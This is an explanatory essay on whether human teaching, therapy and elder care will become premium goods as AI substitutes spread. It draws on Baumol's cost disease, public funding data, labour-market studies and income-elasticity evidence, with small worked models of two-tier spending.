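# Will human-delivered care and teaching become premium goods as AI substitutes spread?

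## What does it mean for human care and teaching to become premium goods?

Teachers, therapists and carers are expensive, and software that does part of their work is getting cheap. AI tutors explain and check schoolwork in conversation, therapy chatbots talk people through distress, robotic pets keep older people company, and monitoring systems watch over them. Several writers expect these substitutes to split each service by income, with most people using the machine while the better-off still see a person.

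In *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher*, Korchevskyi (2026) predicts that every child will soon have an AI tutor, but only children whose parents can pay will have a human teacher. He notes that the price of an AI model of a given ability falls by tens of times within a year, while teachers are scarce: UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, expects the world to need 44 million more of them by 2030. Korchevskyi founded a network of schools in Ukraine and an IT education network that operates in 26 countries, so he has a stake in the value of human teaching. He grants that school systems using AI still keep a teacher in the room.

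### Where the forecast comes from

The idea predates today's chatbots. In March 2019 the journalist Nellie Bowles argued in the *New York Times* that human contact was becoming a luxury, while screens increasingly stood between poor people and their teachers and carers. The Federalist's *The Wealthy’s Analog Snobbery Shouldn’t Crowd Out A Low-Tech Life* (2019), a critical reply in a conservative magazine, recounts her main examples: a low-income resident of Lowell, Massachusetts, who used a digital cat to cope with loneliness, and school districts in Kansas and Utah where pupils spent most of the day silently at laptops. Rich parents, meanwhile, were sending their children to schools without technology. The reply accepted the pattern but disputed the motive, attributing it to a wish for social status. These anecdotes were about screens in general and could not show how common the pattern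 was.

In *The Rich Toss Aside Technology*, Cooperman (2019) wrote that she had once feared the wealthy would keep technology for themselves, but now saw them paying to avoid it. She observed that nannies in Silicon Valley and grandmothers in poor neighbourhoods both kept children away from screens. She saw choice as the difference, since only the nannies' employers could afford the devices.

For her book *The Last Human Job*, the sociologist Allison Pugh interviewed and observed more than 100 people, including therapists, teachers, physicians and chaplains, whose work depends on what she calls connective labour, which means seeing another person and having that person feel seen. She described three possible futures in an interview with Eisenberg, *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us*. Under triage, machines take the easy cases and pass the hard ones to a human, as airline phone lines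 do. Under the inequality model, low-income people get a bot and wealthy people get a person. Under the binary model, machines do the thinking and humans do the feeling. She had seen a version of the binary model at a Silicon Valley school, where "content specialists" taught short lessons to small groups and "advisers" met pupils one to one each week. She could imagine a poorer school saving money by keeping only the advisers.

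Only the inequality model matches the forecast that human care and teaching will become premium goods. Under triage, human attention goes to the most difficult cases, so a rich customer with a simple problem still gets the machine. Pugh's fieldwork supports her account of what connective labour is and how employers weaken it with scripts and checklists, but it doesn't show which of the three futures is most likely.

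The programmer Greg Wilson championed massive open online courses, which offered free university-style teaching to unlimited numbers of students, but he saw most of them turn out worse than the teaching they were meant to improve on. In *How It Will Be Used*, published in December 2024, he expects most low-income children to be "learning" from bots within perhaps ten years, and certainly within twenty, while a shrinking middle class spends more and more of its income on human teachers. He says parents will pay because human teachers get better results and because hiring them proves that the family is still middle class.

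An academic version followed in May 2026, when *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* described a "barbell" economy. In this economy, the owners of AI infrastructure collect most of the gains, a small group of workers earns a premium for verified human presence, routine middle-tier work shrinks, and mass-market consumers buy cheap synthetic goods and services. The paper presents its diagrams of this economy as conceptual sketches that are not based on data.

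### The opposite worry

Other writers fear that AI itself will be the privilege. Ezell (2026), in *Our K-12 school system is sending us a message*, argues that AI programmes are spreading much faster in America's high-income schools, and that poorer pupils will miss out on both the tools and the skills that good jobs will demand. He cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that about 61 per cent of primary teachers with mostly nonwhite pupils had received no AI training, against about 35 per cent of those with mostly white pupils. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) offers some historical support, repeating an earlier finding that digital technology in education has usually produced a "caste system", in which the wealthiest pupils learn online, poorer ones get radio or television and the poorest get nothing.

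The two worries conflict on one point, since Ezell expects poor children to have too little AI and Korchevskyi expects them to have little else. But Ezell's best number is about teachers. The lucky pupil in his account has both the software and an adult who knows how to use it, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* likewise traces the caste system to missing infrastructure, family support and teachers. Ezell could be right first and Korchevskyi later, if rich schools adopt AI before others do and human attention still sets them apart once everyone has it.

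### The terms

A premium good is a version of a service that costs clearly more than the common version and that mainly people with higher incomes use. One example is a business-class seat on a plane that gets economy passengers to the same airport at the same time. A high price alone doesn't make a service premium. An emergency plumber charges far more at midnight than on a weekday morning, but the midnight visit isn't a premium good because rich and poor people alike call a plumber when a pipe bursts.

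In a two-tier system, income determines whether a person deals mainly with humans or AI. A bank that gives its wealthiest customers a named adviser and everyone else a chatbot already works this way. Customers with an adviser are in the human tier even if the adviser uses AI to prepare for the meeting.

Many services will be hybrids, in which AI does part of the work and a person teaches, supports or supervises. For example, a class might practise fractions with an AI tutor while the teacher helps whoever is stuck. Hybrids make the forecast harder to check, because a school with one teacher for fifteen pupils and a school with one for sixty can both offer "AI with a teacher", even though pupils in the second may hardly speak to theirs. Where hybrids are the norm, the two tiers would differ in how many minutes of human attention each person gets.

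Relative price is the price of one thing measured in other things. Suppose an hour of therapy costs $150 and a tablet computer $300, and ten years later both cost $200. The therapist's fee has risen by a third in dollars but doubled in tablets, from half a tablet to a whole one. Whether clients can still afford therapy also depends on their pay. Someone who earns $25 an hour works six hours to pay for the $150 session. If that wage also rises by a third, the $200 session still takes six hours of work.

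Income elasticity is the percentage change in spending on something when income rises by one per cent, with prices unchanged:

income elasticity = percentage change in spending ÷ percentage change in income

Suppose a family earns $50,000 and spends $1,000 of it on tutoring, and its income then rises by 10 per cent, to $55,000. If it now spends $1,200 on tutoring, 20 per cent more, its income elasticity for tutoring is 2, and tutoring's share of its budget has grown from 2 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. If it spends $1,050, the elasticity is 0.5 and the share has shrunk. Economists call a good with an elasticity above one a luxury, so even takeaway meals are a luxury if spending on them grows faster than income. Bowles and Cooperman use the everyday meaning, something exclusive, which is closer to a premium good. Human teaching could become a luxury in the economist's sense, with everybody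 spending a larger share of their income on it as they grow richer, without becoming a premium good.

A credence good is a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge well even after receiving it. For example, a driver rarely knows whether the part a mechanic replaced was worn out. Similarly, a therapy client who feels better after three months cannot tell how much they would have improved without therapy. Buyers therefore rely on signs of quality, and the presence of a trained human may be one of them.

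### Who pays

Governments or insurers, rather than families, often pay for teachers and carers. In those cases, human service becomes a premium good only if these payers withdraw it, which they can do quietly by paying too little to attract workers.

Of the three services, schooling relies most on public money. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports in *Key system-level indicators of education finance* that governments spent an average of $12,438 per pupil below university level in 2022. Private and foreign sources added $1,088, or about 8 per cent of the total. These figures exclude private tutoring, through which many families buy extra human attention.

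Governments have a motive to spend less on teachers. The OECD (2025) puts public spending on primary and secondary teaching staff at about 1.89 per cent of GDP on average, so a 10 per cent pay rise would cost nearly 0.2 per cent of GDP. Education's share of public budgets also fell, from 10.9 per cent in 2015 to 10.1 per cent in 2022. But governments were not yet withdrawing from education, as spending per student across all levels, including universities, rose by 11.9 per cent after inflation over the same years.

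Therapy in the United States is much further along. Axios' *A third of psychologists won't take insurance* (2024) reports that 34 per cent of psychologists in the American Psychological Association's 2024 survey accepted no insurance, and 82 per cent of those blamed low reimbursement. A session without insurance cost about $100 to $200. The share accepting no insurance rose to 38 per cent in the 2025 survey, according to MoneyGeek's *Why In-Network Mental Health Care Is So Hard to Find*. Patients are more than twice as likely to pay the whole bill themselves for a mental health visit as for a visit to a primary care doctor, according to federal survey data that journalists analysed for ProPublica's *Why I Left the Network*.

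Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, shows how a payer can reduce access to care without announcing it. MoneyGeek cites research in the journal *Health Affairs* that found Medicaid paid psychiatrists, on average, 81 per cent of what Medicare, the public insurance for older people, pays them. In Pennsylvania the figure was as low as 46 per cent, so a patient there may struggle to find a psychiatrist who accepts Medicaid.

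Elder care falls between the two. About four in five dollars spent on long-term care in OECD countries come from public sources, and few people could afford care without that funding. The OECD's *Long-term care spending and unit costs* estimates that, before public support, home care for someone with severe needs, defined as about 41 hours a week, would cost an average of 292 per cent of an older person's median income across 22 countries and regions. Public support varies enormously. The OECD's *Cost-sharing and the current adequacy of LTC systems* finds that, even after public support, the person's own share of the cost of such care exceeds the median income in seven of the places it compares.

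The United States has long divided elder care into medical and personal help. After a patient leaves hospital, Medicare covers at most 100 days of skilled nursing or of medical care at home, according to Penn LDI (2025), a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Medicaid pays for long-term help with daily life, but only for people who pass a strict means test, and most others must pay for it themselves. Private sources covered 30.6 per cent of US long-term care spending in 2023, and nearly half of that was paid out of pocket (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Under these rules, the people most likely to lose a human carer are those who have slightly too much money to qualify for Medicaid but far too little to hire anyone.

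Spending figures also leave out unpaid relatives, who are the most common carers. Public support covers just over 60 per cent of the cost of formal care on average, but only 14 per cent when an adult child does the same work. A care machine may therefore replace a relative's visits, or time the person would have spent alone, more often than it replaces a nurse.

### Four conditions

The forecast joins four claims, and it comes true only where all of them hold:

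1. Human service becomes dearer relative to the incomes of many people.
2. Buyers still value having a human.
3. AI is good enough for payers to adopt it for others.
4. No public guarantee evens out access to humans.

Rising fees alone do not show whether human care and teaching have become more expensive relative to incomes. Economists have long expected labour-heavy services to rise in price relative to manufactured goods, an effect they call cost disease, but as the therapy example shows, a client whose wage keeps pace with the fee is no worse off. The better test is how many hours a person on a middle or low wage must work to pay for one hour of a teacher's or carer's time. If that number stays flat, human care and teaching can remain ordinary purchases however cheap the software gets.

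If buyers stopped caring whether a human served them, human teaching would disappear, as lift attendants did. Their reasons for caring also matter. Parents who pay for results should stop paying for human teaching once an AI tutor teaches as well as a human. That wouldn't give parents who pay for status, the other motive Wilson describes, a reason to stop, and a cheap tutor in every home might make them want something scarcer even more.

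The claim about payers depends largely on the words "for others", because school boards, insurers and local councils choose services that they will not use themselves. Wilson repeats an old quip that online education is what everyone wants for everyone else's kids, which he thinks came true during the pandemic. A payer can also choose AI without believing that it equals a good teacher. In a *New York Times* column excerpted in IPK's *Human Interaction Is Now a Luxury Good*, Jessica Grose writes that she often hears AI tutoring and chatbot therapy defended as "better than nothing". She objects that people accept this argument without considering what they lose when everyday human contact goes. The argument is strongest where the alternative is nothing, as on a long waiting list, and weakest where a payer uses it to justify replacing a teacher who is already there.

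Human care in Finland is extremely expensive, but it is not a premium good because the public scheme pays for most of it. Without public support, home care for severe needs would cost an older Finn 754 per cent of median income, one of the highest figures in the OECD. The scheme covers about 97 per cent of that cost, leaving the person to pay 22 per cent of median income.

The forecast is right only if all four claims are true. If each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 41 per cent. But they are not independent, because as human service gets more expensive, AI becomes more attractive to payers and a public guarantee becomes harder to afford. This makes the claims more likely to come true together. A strong attachment to human service has the opposite effect, because parents who would pay a great deal for a human teacher may also vote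 to keep one in every public school.

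## Why would human service grow dearer as AI grows cheaper?

The forecast holds only if human teaching and care become more expensive relative to many people's incomes. The main reason to expect this is cost disease, an idea that the economists William Baumol and William Bowen developed in the 1960s while studying why theatres and orchestras were always short of money. In their 1966 book, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, they observed that a 45-minute Schubert quartet still took four players a total of three hours of labour, while the labour needed to make a car kept falling.

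Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, extended the idea to whole economies by dividing work into two kinds. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of labour it took to make, so manufacturers can keep cutting them. But people judge teaching partly by how much of a teacher's time each child gets, so a school that doubles its class sizes has made its product worse. Baumol knew about teaching machines and closed-circuit television but still thought class sizes had fairly firm limits.

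### Baumol's model

Suppose an economy has only two sectors, tutoring and manufacturing. Tutors give the same number of lessons per hour every year, while output per hour in manufacturing grows at a steady rate r:

lessons = a × L₁

goods = b × L₂ × e^(rt)

L₁ and L₂ are the hours people work in each sector, a and b are constants, t is the number of years, and e^(rt) represents compound growth.

Baumol assumed that labour is the only cost and that both sectors pay the same wage, because tutors who fell further and further behind factory workers would eventually leave for the factory. He also assumed that wages keep pace with productivity in manufacturing, which makes the wage W × e^(rt). Dividing the wage by output per hour gives the cost of one unit:

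cost of a lesson = W × e^(rt) ÷ a

cost of a good = W × e^(rt) ÷ (b × e^(rt)) = W ÷ b

In manufacturing, the rise in wages cancels out because each hour yields more goods. In tutoring, nothing offsets it. The relative price of a lesson is therefore:

cost of a lesson ÷ cost of a good = (b ÷ a) × e^(rt)

This ratio rises without limit. Wages don't appear in it, so it rises even if money wages stay flat. In that case, the price of lessons stays the same while goods get cheaper.

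Baumol concluded that the output of services like tutoring would tend to decline, and might eventually vanish, unless people were willing to keep buying them at almost any price. In his own, much milder illustration, households always spend the same share of their budgets on lessons, so the same share of workers can earn a living as tutors, and they give as many lessons as before. Tutoring shrinks only relative to the growing quantity of goods.

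Baumol expected services that people can easily do without to "retreat into the category of luxury goods", as handmade furniture and made-to-measure clothes already had, or to be taken over by amateurs. But families seemed willing to pay ever larger college fees, and cities had to pay for schools whatever they cost, so he expected spending on education to keep growing, along with the strain on public budgets. His model therefore predicts that human teaching will become a premium good if people can easily do without it, but that most people will keep paying for it, while objecting to the cost, if they treat it as they have treated schooling.

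### What a family pays

Suppose a tutor charges $40 an hour and two families each earn $20 an hour. Tutoring becomes no more productive, but productivity elsewhere grows by 3 per cent a year and wages in general rise with it, doubling in about 24 years. One family's pay doubles too, while the other's stays at $20 an hour.

| | At the start | After 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor's fee for an hour | $40 | $80 |
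| Pair of headphones | $40 | $40 |
| Work needed per lesson, family whose pay keeps up | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Work needed per lesson, family whose pay stands still | 2 hours | 4 hours |

The lesson's relative price has doubled, from one pair of headphones to two. But a family whose pay kept up with the lesson's price works as long for it as before, and the rest of its pay buys twice as many goods, so it could easily afford more tutoring than it used to. *Baumol's common cold* notes that Baumol made much the same point in a 2012 book, where he argued that a society that grows richer can afford the rising cost of its string quartets.

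Cost disease alone therefore doesn't make human service unaffordable for anyone. Families find it harder to afford only if their pay grows more slowly than the fee. A family whose pay grew by 1 per cent a year would need a little over three hours of work per lesson by the end. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* likewise links poorer people's inability to afford personal services to growing income inequality.

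The cost of human service to each person also depends on how many people share a worker's time. If parents earn as much as their child's teacher, an hour of teaching in a class of 25 costs each family about two and a half minutes' pay. One-to-one care is far harder to afford. However fast productivity grows, someone who earns a carer's wage and needs 41 hours of care a week, the OECD's benchmark for severe needs, would have to work 41 hours a week to pay for it, with nothing left for food or rent.

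### The record in schools and hospitals

William Nordhaus tested the model in 2008 with data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. He found that prices rose faster where productivity grew more slowly, according to *Productivity growth in Europe*, a study by Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor from Ireland's finance department and Economic and Social Research Institute. He also found that output grew faster in the industries with rapid productivity growth, so consumers used much of the gain to buy more of what had become cheaper.

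Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, repeated the price test on 139 American industries from 1987 to 2016, this time including many services. Prices again rose more in industries with slower productivity growth. They rose most in industries that had both the lowest productivity growth and the highest share of college graduates among workers, such as schools and hospitals. Price rises had little relationship with the amount of federal regulation, or with market concentration once they excluded tobacco and oil products.

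Their figures for American public schools cover a longer period. Spending per pupil, adjusted for inflation, rose from $2,311 in 1950 to $12,673 in 2013, and test scores did not improve enough to justify it. Spending on instruction per teacher, which is mostly pay and benefits, rose about 2.6 times, or 1.5 per cent a year, half the pace in the tutoring example. Most of the remaining increase came from hiring, since the number of teachers and classroom aides per pupil roughly doubled. American pupils therefore got much more adult attention as it became more expensive, which is the opposite of what happens when a service becomes a luxury.

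Helland and Tabarrok also considered other common explanations for rising costs in education and health care. Administrators do not seem to be the cause, because their share of spending at public colleges stayed at about 16 per cent from 1980 to 2014. By most estimates, teachers' unions raise pay by only about 5 per cent, too little to explain decades of growth. Payments for medical malpractice make up about 0.12 per cent of American health spending.

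In Helland and Tabarrok's data, the average real incomes of American nurses and physicians roughly tripled between 1960 and 2016, while those of bus drivers and barbers hardly rose. Bus driving hasn't become much more productive either, so stagnant productivity alone can't explain the difference. They argue that nurses have skills that have become more valuable across the economy. If working hours stayed about the same, a bus driver paying a nurse directly would have had to work about three times as long for an hour of nursing in 2016 as in 1960.

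This also suggests that pay could diverge across the three services. Teachers, therapists and nurses are mostly graduates, and hospitals and schools have to compete for them with law firms and software companies. Many home carers have little formal training, so their pay could change more like a bus driver's.

The explanation is weaker for colleges. In Education Next's *Does the Baumol Effect Explain Rising College Costs?*, the policy analyst Andrew Gillen points out that American faculty salaries rose only 9 per cent after inflation between 1970 and 2016. Between 1999 and 2015, faculty pay per student rose by $568 while total spending per student rose by $5,556, so almost 90 per cent of the increase must have come from something else. Helland and Tabarrok relied on colleges' "instructional costs", which Gillen says also include some research, computing and building costs. He admits that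 his own calculation leaves out benefits, but it's hard to see how they could close such a large gap.

Other critics accept the Baumol effect but think governments have made it much worse. Bryan Caplan argues in Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High* that without huge public spending, demand for teachers and doctors would have grown less, and so would their wages. Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, blames governments for subsidising demand while restricting supply. Helland and Tabarrok's main reply to such explanations is that people buy less when waste or regulation raises prices, whereas Americans bought more education and health care. But subsidies would also make people buy more at higher prices, so this doesn't rule out Caplan's view. Kling raises a better objection. Health spending has risen at a similar rate in most developed countries, despite their different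 policies. But he also wonders whether the policies are so different, since patients in most of these countries pay little out of pocket.

If Caplan is right, a government that stopped paying for human teachers would reduce the demand that keeps their pay high. Private lessons would then become somewhat cheaper for the families who had to start buying them.

European evidence shows a smaller effect. Hennessy and colleagues studied 16 sectors in 16 countries from 1995 to 2020. Where a sector's labour productivity grew one percentage point faster, its prices grew about 0.18 points more slowly, or 0.41 points in a group of six core countries that included France and Germany. In Baumol's simple model, the difference would be a full point. But their statistical method removes each sector's average growth, so it mainly compares years of faster and slower growth within a sector. The estimates therefore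 capture little of the slow divergence between teaching and manufacturing over several decades. The researchers also acknowledge that the output of public services is hard to measure.

The European data did support Baumol's assumption about wages. Pay grew no faster in sectors where labour productivity grew faster, so European teachers and carers broadly shared in gains made elsewhere. The data showed no sign that cost disease had held back growth in the economy as a whole.

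### When AI does part of the job

AI could cure cost disease, also called the Baumol effect, by giving teaching and care the productivity growth they have lacked. Helland and Tabarrok argued in 2019 that the effect will fade as machines get better at replacing labour. Their example of what was already possible was the Math Emporium at Virginia Tech in the United States. About 8,000 students a year took introductory maths there at computers in a former department store, with four instructors leading seven courses and human help available on request. More students passed than under the old system.

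The Emporium cut the cost of learning maths by reducing the hours students spent with instructors. Each of those hours still cost as much as before. That suits a family that only wants its child to learn algebra, provided the software teaches well. But if a family wants its child to spend time with an adult who knows them, it is paying for the instructor's time, and software can't produce more of that.

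AI can free up hours that staff already work. Imagine a home nurse who spends 30 hours a week with patients and 10 on records. If AI cuts the records to two hours, she can spend 38 hours with patients, and each of those hours costs about 21 per cent less. But she can make this saving only once. If wages grow by 3 per cent a year, an hour with patients will cost as much as it did before after eight years. Baumol described something similar in shops, where self-service and supermarkets made staff more productive but didn't start the continuous productivity growth found in factories.

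### When AI raises productivity elsewhere

AI could also make the cost disease worse. If AI raised productivity growth in the rest of the economy from 3 to 6 per cent a year, and wages followed, the tutor's fee would double in 12 years instead of 24. Families whose pay kept up could still afford the tutor, but those whose pay lagged would fall behind twice as fast.

Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, models this possibility. He defines first-personal skill as what people learn by living through situations, such as a teacher's sense that a pupil has stopped taking anything in. He assumes that no training data contain this experience, so AI can never supply the skill, however cheap computing becomes. In the model, as AI takes over other tasks, spending shifts towards the work that only humans can do. People with first-personal skill are in limited supply, so their wages rise. Their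 wages eventually overtake those of people with ordinary cognitive skills if the remaining human work depends heavily enough on first-personal skill.

Wong's conclusion depends on his assumption that AI can't learn these skills from recordings and text, which he defends but doesn't prove. In his opening example, IKEA introduced a chatbot in 2021 that was soon resolving about 47 per cent of customer inquiries, and retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants. Wong uses this to argue that human contact keeps its value, but if one company can move 8,500 people into a job built on human contact, such workers may not be very scarce.

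The mechanism also requires wages to rise with productivity. If the gains from AI go mostly to the owners of AI companies, wages may stagnate while goods become very cheap. Tutors' fees would then stagnate too, and an ordinary worker would have to work as many hours as before to pay for a lesson. But the owners could still bid up fees, making lessons harder for workers to afford, if they spent enough of their new wealth on hiring tutors for themselves.

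### When displaced workers turn to care

Cost disease raises teachers' pay because teachers could earn more elsewhere. If AI removes those other jobs, the same mechanism lowers their pay. Helland and Tabarrok point out that training more programmers and statisticians would make medical care cheaper by lowering the price of skilled labour in general. An AI system that replaces programmers should have a similar effect, since graduates who can't get software jobs may settle for a teacher's salary.

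Suppose a town spends a fixed amount on home care and employs 100 carers at $20 an hour. If 20 displaced office workers also become carers and the town employs them all, pay falls to about $16.70 an hour. Older residents get 20 per cent more human care for the same money. A minimum wage would limit the fall in pay, but some of the newcomers would not find work.

How far pay falls depends on how many people can do the job, and AI can change that too. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* compares two American occupations that both lost routine tasks to computers. Software took over the simple parts of an accounting clerk's job, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult parts. Fewer people qualified, employment fell by 32 per cent, and wages rose by 39 per cent. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the hard parts, such as pricing and tracking,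 and left counting and stocking shelves. Almost anyone could now do the work, so employment rose by 175 per cent and wages fell by 13 per cent.

They then looked for the same pattern in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured expertise by the words in job descriptions, on the theory that expert tasks need rarer and more specialised vocabulary. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 per cent, and they fell in proportion when required expertise fell.

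The same AI could therefore push teachers' pay in either direction. If it does marking and paperwork, teachers will spend their time explaining, motivating and handling difficult classes, and good ones will become scarcer and better paid. If it does the explaining, a school may need only a friendly adult to keep order and encourage the children. Many more people could do that job, so it would pay less. The Silicon Valley school that Pugh visited had already separated the two roles. Schools have been adding lower-paid staff for decades. Helland and Tabarrok report that American public schools had almost no instructional aides in 1970, but about one for every five teachers by 2015.

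Health care could change in the same way. Autor and Thompson suggest that AI diagnosis could reduce doctors' pay by ending their near-monopoly on diagnosis, while nurse practitioners earn more by taking on work that only doctors used to do. Rural patients might then find it easier to see a human, though usually not a doctor. The change depends on licensing rules, which Autor and Thompson expect medical associations to defend. Therapists and teachers are licensed too, but home care has fewer barriers, so displaced workers would probably move into it first.

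An ageing population will need more carers, which should support their pay, but the example of the inventory clerks shows that rising demand doesn't guarantee this. Online shopping created enormous demand for warehouse workers, and their pay still fell because the number of people able to do the job grew even faster.

There is little sign of such a fall so far. Wong cites two 2025 studies that found almost no effect on the earnings of senior workers in AI-exposed jobs up to 2024, although companies were hiring fewer beginners. Those beginners are the most likely to choose teaching or nursing instead, so an effect on pay might appear first among new recruits. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but are much less sure about 2040 and 2050.

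Lower pay for carers wouldn't help everyone equally. A former office worker whose own pay has fallen to a carer's level must still work at least an hour to pay for each hour of care, while a surgeon might need to work only a few minutes. Governments and insurers would most clearly benefit, because they could hire more human carers on the same budget. They would also save less by replacing carers with machines.

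## Will people spend more on human service as they grow richer?

As goods get cheaper, households have money to spare, and how they spend it will affect the pay of teachers and carers. Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year, half of it on things whose price AI and robots then cut in half. It can now buy everything it bought before for $30,000, and could spend the remaining $10,000 on more machine-made things or on a human tutor.

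In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argued in April 2026 that a growing share of spending will go to the "relational sector", meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on the human who provides them. He compares automation to the change in farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 per cent now. Food became cheap, but people can only eat so much, so they spent the savings on other things, and workers moved into producing those. Imas expects AI to make most goods cheap in the same way, with spending moving to teachers, nurses, therapists, personal chefs and craft brewers. Cost disease would add to the shift by making human services more expensive, but he thinks the shift would happen even if productivity grew equally fast everywhere.

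Imas's argument requires human service to have a high income elasticity. To explain why it would, he uses the French thinker René Girard's idea that people want things partly because others want them too. People stop wanting food once they have eaten enough, but the wish to be ahead of the neighbours has no such limit. Imas thinks human work satisfies this wish better than machine work, which anyone can copy, and his experiments on exclusivity support part of this. The theory fits a personal chef better than a nurse, since few people want a nurse because their neighbours lack one. Where it does fit, people value human service partly because others go without it, which is close to the definition of a premium good.

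Imas opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began adding baristas. Its chief executive said that ceramic cups, better seats and handwritten notes on cups had persuaded customers to stay longer. But only the notes need a person, so the example doesn't show how much of the effect came from the staff.

He limits his claim to rich countries, and he accepts that workers' total share of national income may fall.

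### How spending changes with income

Imas's main evidence is *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), which examines why workers in 39 countries moved from farms to factories and then to services after the Second World War. Services can grow as a share of the economy in two ways. Under the price effect, services become more expensive relative to goods and people hardly cut back, so services take a larger share of spending. Under the income effect, people spend a larger share of their money on services as they grow richer, even if prices stay the same.

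The three economists estimated how demand responded to prices and to income, then calculated how much of the change within countries each could account for. Prices alone accounted for 27 per cent of the change their model predicted in service jobs relative to manufacturing jobs, which leaves 73 per cent for income. Imas puts the income share at over 75 per cent.

An earlier study of the United States by the economist Timo Boppart attributed the shift in spending toward services roughly equally to prices and incomes. Comin and colleagues trace much of the difference between his result and theirs to how his model treats prices. It assumes that people respond less and less to the price of services as the economy grows, so rising prices increase spending on services by more. When they tested both models on artificial data, Boppart's attributed four times as much of the shift to prices as theirs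 did. The exact share due to income therefore depends on how economists model demand, but both studies found a substantial income effect.

The income effect may also be weaker in countries that are already rich. Comin and colleagues' national data imply an income elasticity for services of 1.29 in Tanzania in 2000 but only 1.04 in the Netherlands. At 1.04, doubling everyone's income would raise services' share of spending by about 3 per cent, for example from 70 to 72 per cent.

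"Services" is also a broad category that includes both therapy and car insurance. When the economists divided the economy into nine sectors, the finance, insurance and real estate sector had the highest income elasticity. They left out government services, which in many countries would include most schoolteachers, because much of the data was missing.

Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2018) used much finer categories. It matched the purchases of about 92,000 American households with industry accounts that show how much of each product's cost goes to workers. The share of spending that went to workers was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th. That gap is about the size of the fall in American workers' share of national income in recent decades.

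Imas also cites the 2022 US Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which households in the top fifth by income spent about 4.3 times as much overall as those in the bottom fifth. The ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

### Human contact or just expensive services?

None of these studies measured human contact. Hubmer counted all the pay along a product's supply chain, so the pay of an engineer whom the buyer never meets counts the same as a nurse's. Hubmer's 2023 *Supplement to “The Race Between Preferences and Technology”* gives figures for broad categories of spending, so we can check whether the luxuries are the services with the most contact.

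| Category | Income elasticity | Share of cost that goes to labour |
|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 1.97 | 66% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 1.68 | 71% |
| Finance and insurance | 1.66 | 63% |
| Education | 1.43 | 79% |
| Health care and social assistance | 1.35 | 75% |
| Cars, electronics and similar goods | 1.17 | 66% |
| Retail | 0.74 | 72% |
| Housing | 0.46 | 17% |

Education and health care are both luxuries in the economist's sense that spending on them rises faster than income, as Imas would expect. But so are cars and electronics, and finance and insurance have a higher elasticity than either education or health care, though few people buy insurance for human contact. Retail is not a luxury, even though shop assistants deal with customers all day, but it is an imperfect test because spending in shops mostly follows the goods they sell.

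The link between income and labour-intensive spending held when Hubmer removed any one broad sector, including housing. It almost vanished when he divided spending only into services and manufacturing, because manufactured goods contain nearly as much labour as services do. The rich therefore buy labour-intensive things of all kinds, including many made in factories.

The survey also counts only what households pay directly. Health care makes up about 3 per cent of the spending it records but 17 per cent of all American consumption, because insurers and governments pay most of the bills. Free public schooling doesn't appear, so "education" means mainly fees, which cover much besides teachers' time, as Gillen's figures for American colleges showed.

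Some of the pattern may also reflect upbringing rather than money. When Hubmer controlled for education and occupation, the link between luxuries and labour weakened by about a fifth. People with degrees may value teaching more, so a pay rise alone might not make other families spend like them. But Hubmer points out that growth produces more graduates, so this part of the effect could still spread as a country grows richer.

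Richer Americans spend a larger share of their own money on education and care. We can't tell from the data whether they would still do so if a machine offered the same results, because no machine did until recently.

### A small model of two tiers

The economist Philip Trammell had published a more sceptical essay a few weeks before Imas, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins by showing how Imas could be right, with a model in which people enjoy only machine goods, K, and human service, L:

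enjoyment = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of enjoyment and human service at most 1, so nobody in this model is especially fond of human service. But each extra unit of either adds less than the one before:

value of a little more K = 10e^−K

value of a little more L = e^−L

Suppose there are five units of machine goods and one of human service for each person, and the average budget is 1. A small additional amount is then worth about 0.07 per unit for machine goods and 0.37 per unit for human service. Prices are proportional to these values, so a unit of human service costs about five and a half times as much. For the average budget to buy exactly what is available, machine goods must cost about 0.1 per unit and human service about 0.5.

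Someone poorer than average starts by buying only machine goods, because the first units are cheap and very enjoyable. By the fourth unit, another penny spent on machine goods adds no more enjoyment than a penny spent on human service. Four units cost about 0.38, so anyone with a smaller budget buys no human service. Above that level, people buy equal extra amounts of both, and human service takes about 5/6 of any extra spending because it costs five times as much.

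| Budget (average = 1) | Machine goods | Human service | Share of budget spent on human service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.38 | 4.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 52% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 68% |
| 10 | 19.6 | 15.6 | 81% |

In this small model of a two-tier system, everyone has the same tastes, but people below the threshold buy only machine goods while the rich spend most of their money on human service. Someone who saw only their purchases might wrongly conclude that the poor don't care about human service.

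If the supply of machine goods doubles to ten units per person, they become so cheap that the threshold falls from 38 per cent of the average budget to about 1 per cent. Nearly everyone can then afford some human service, and the average person spends almost 99 per cent of their budget on it.

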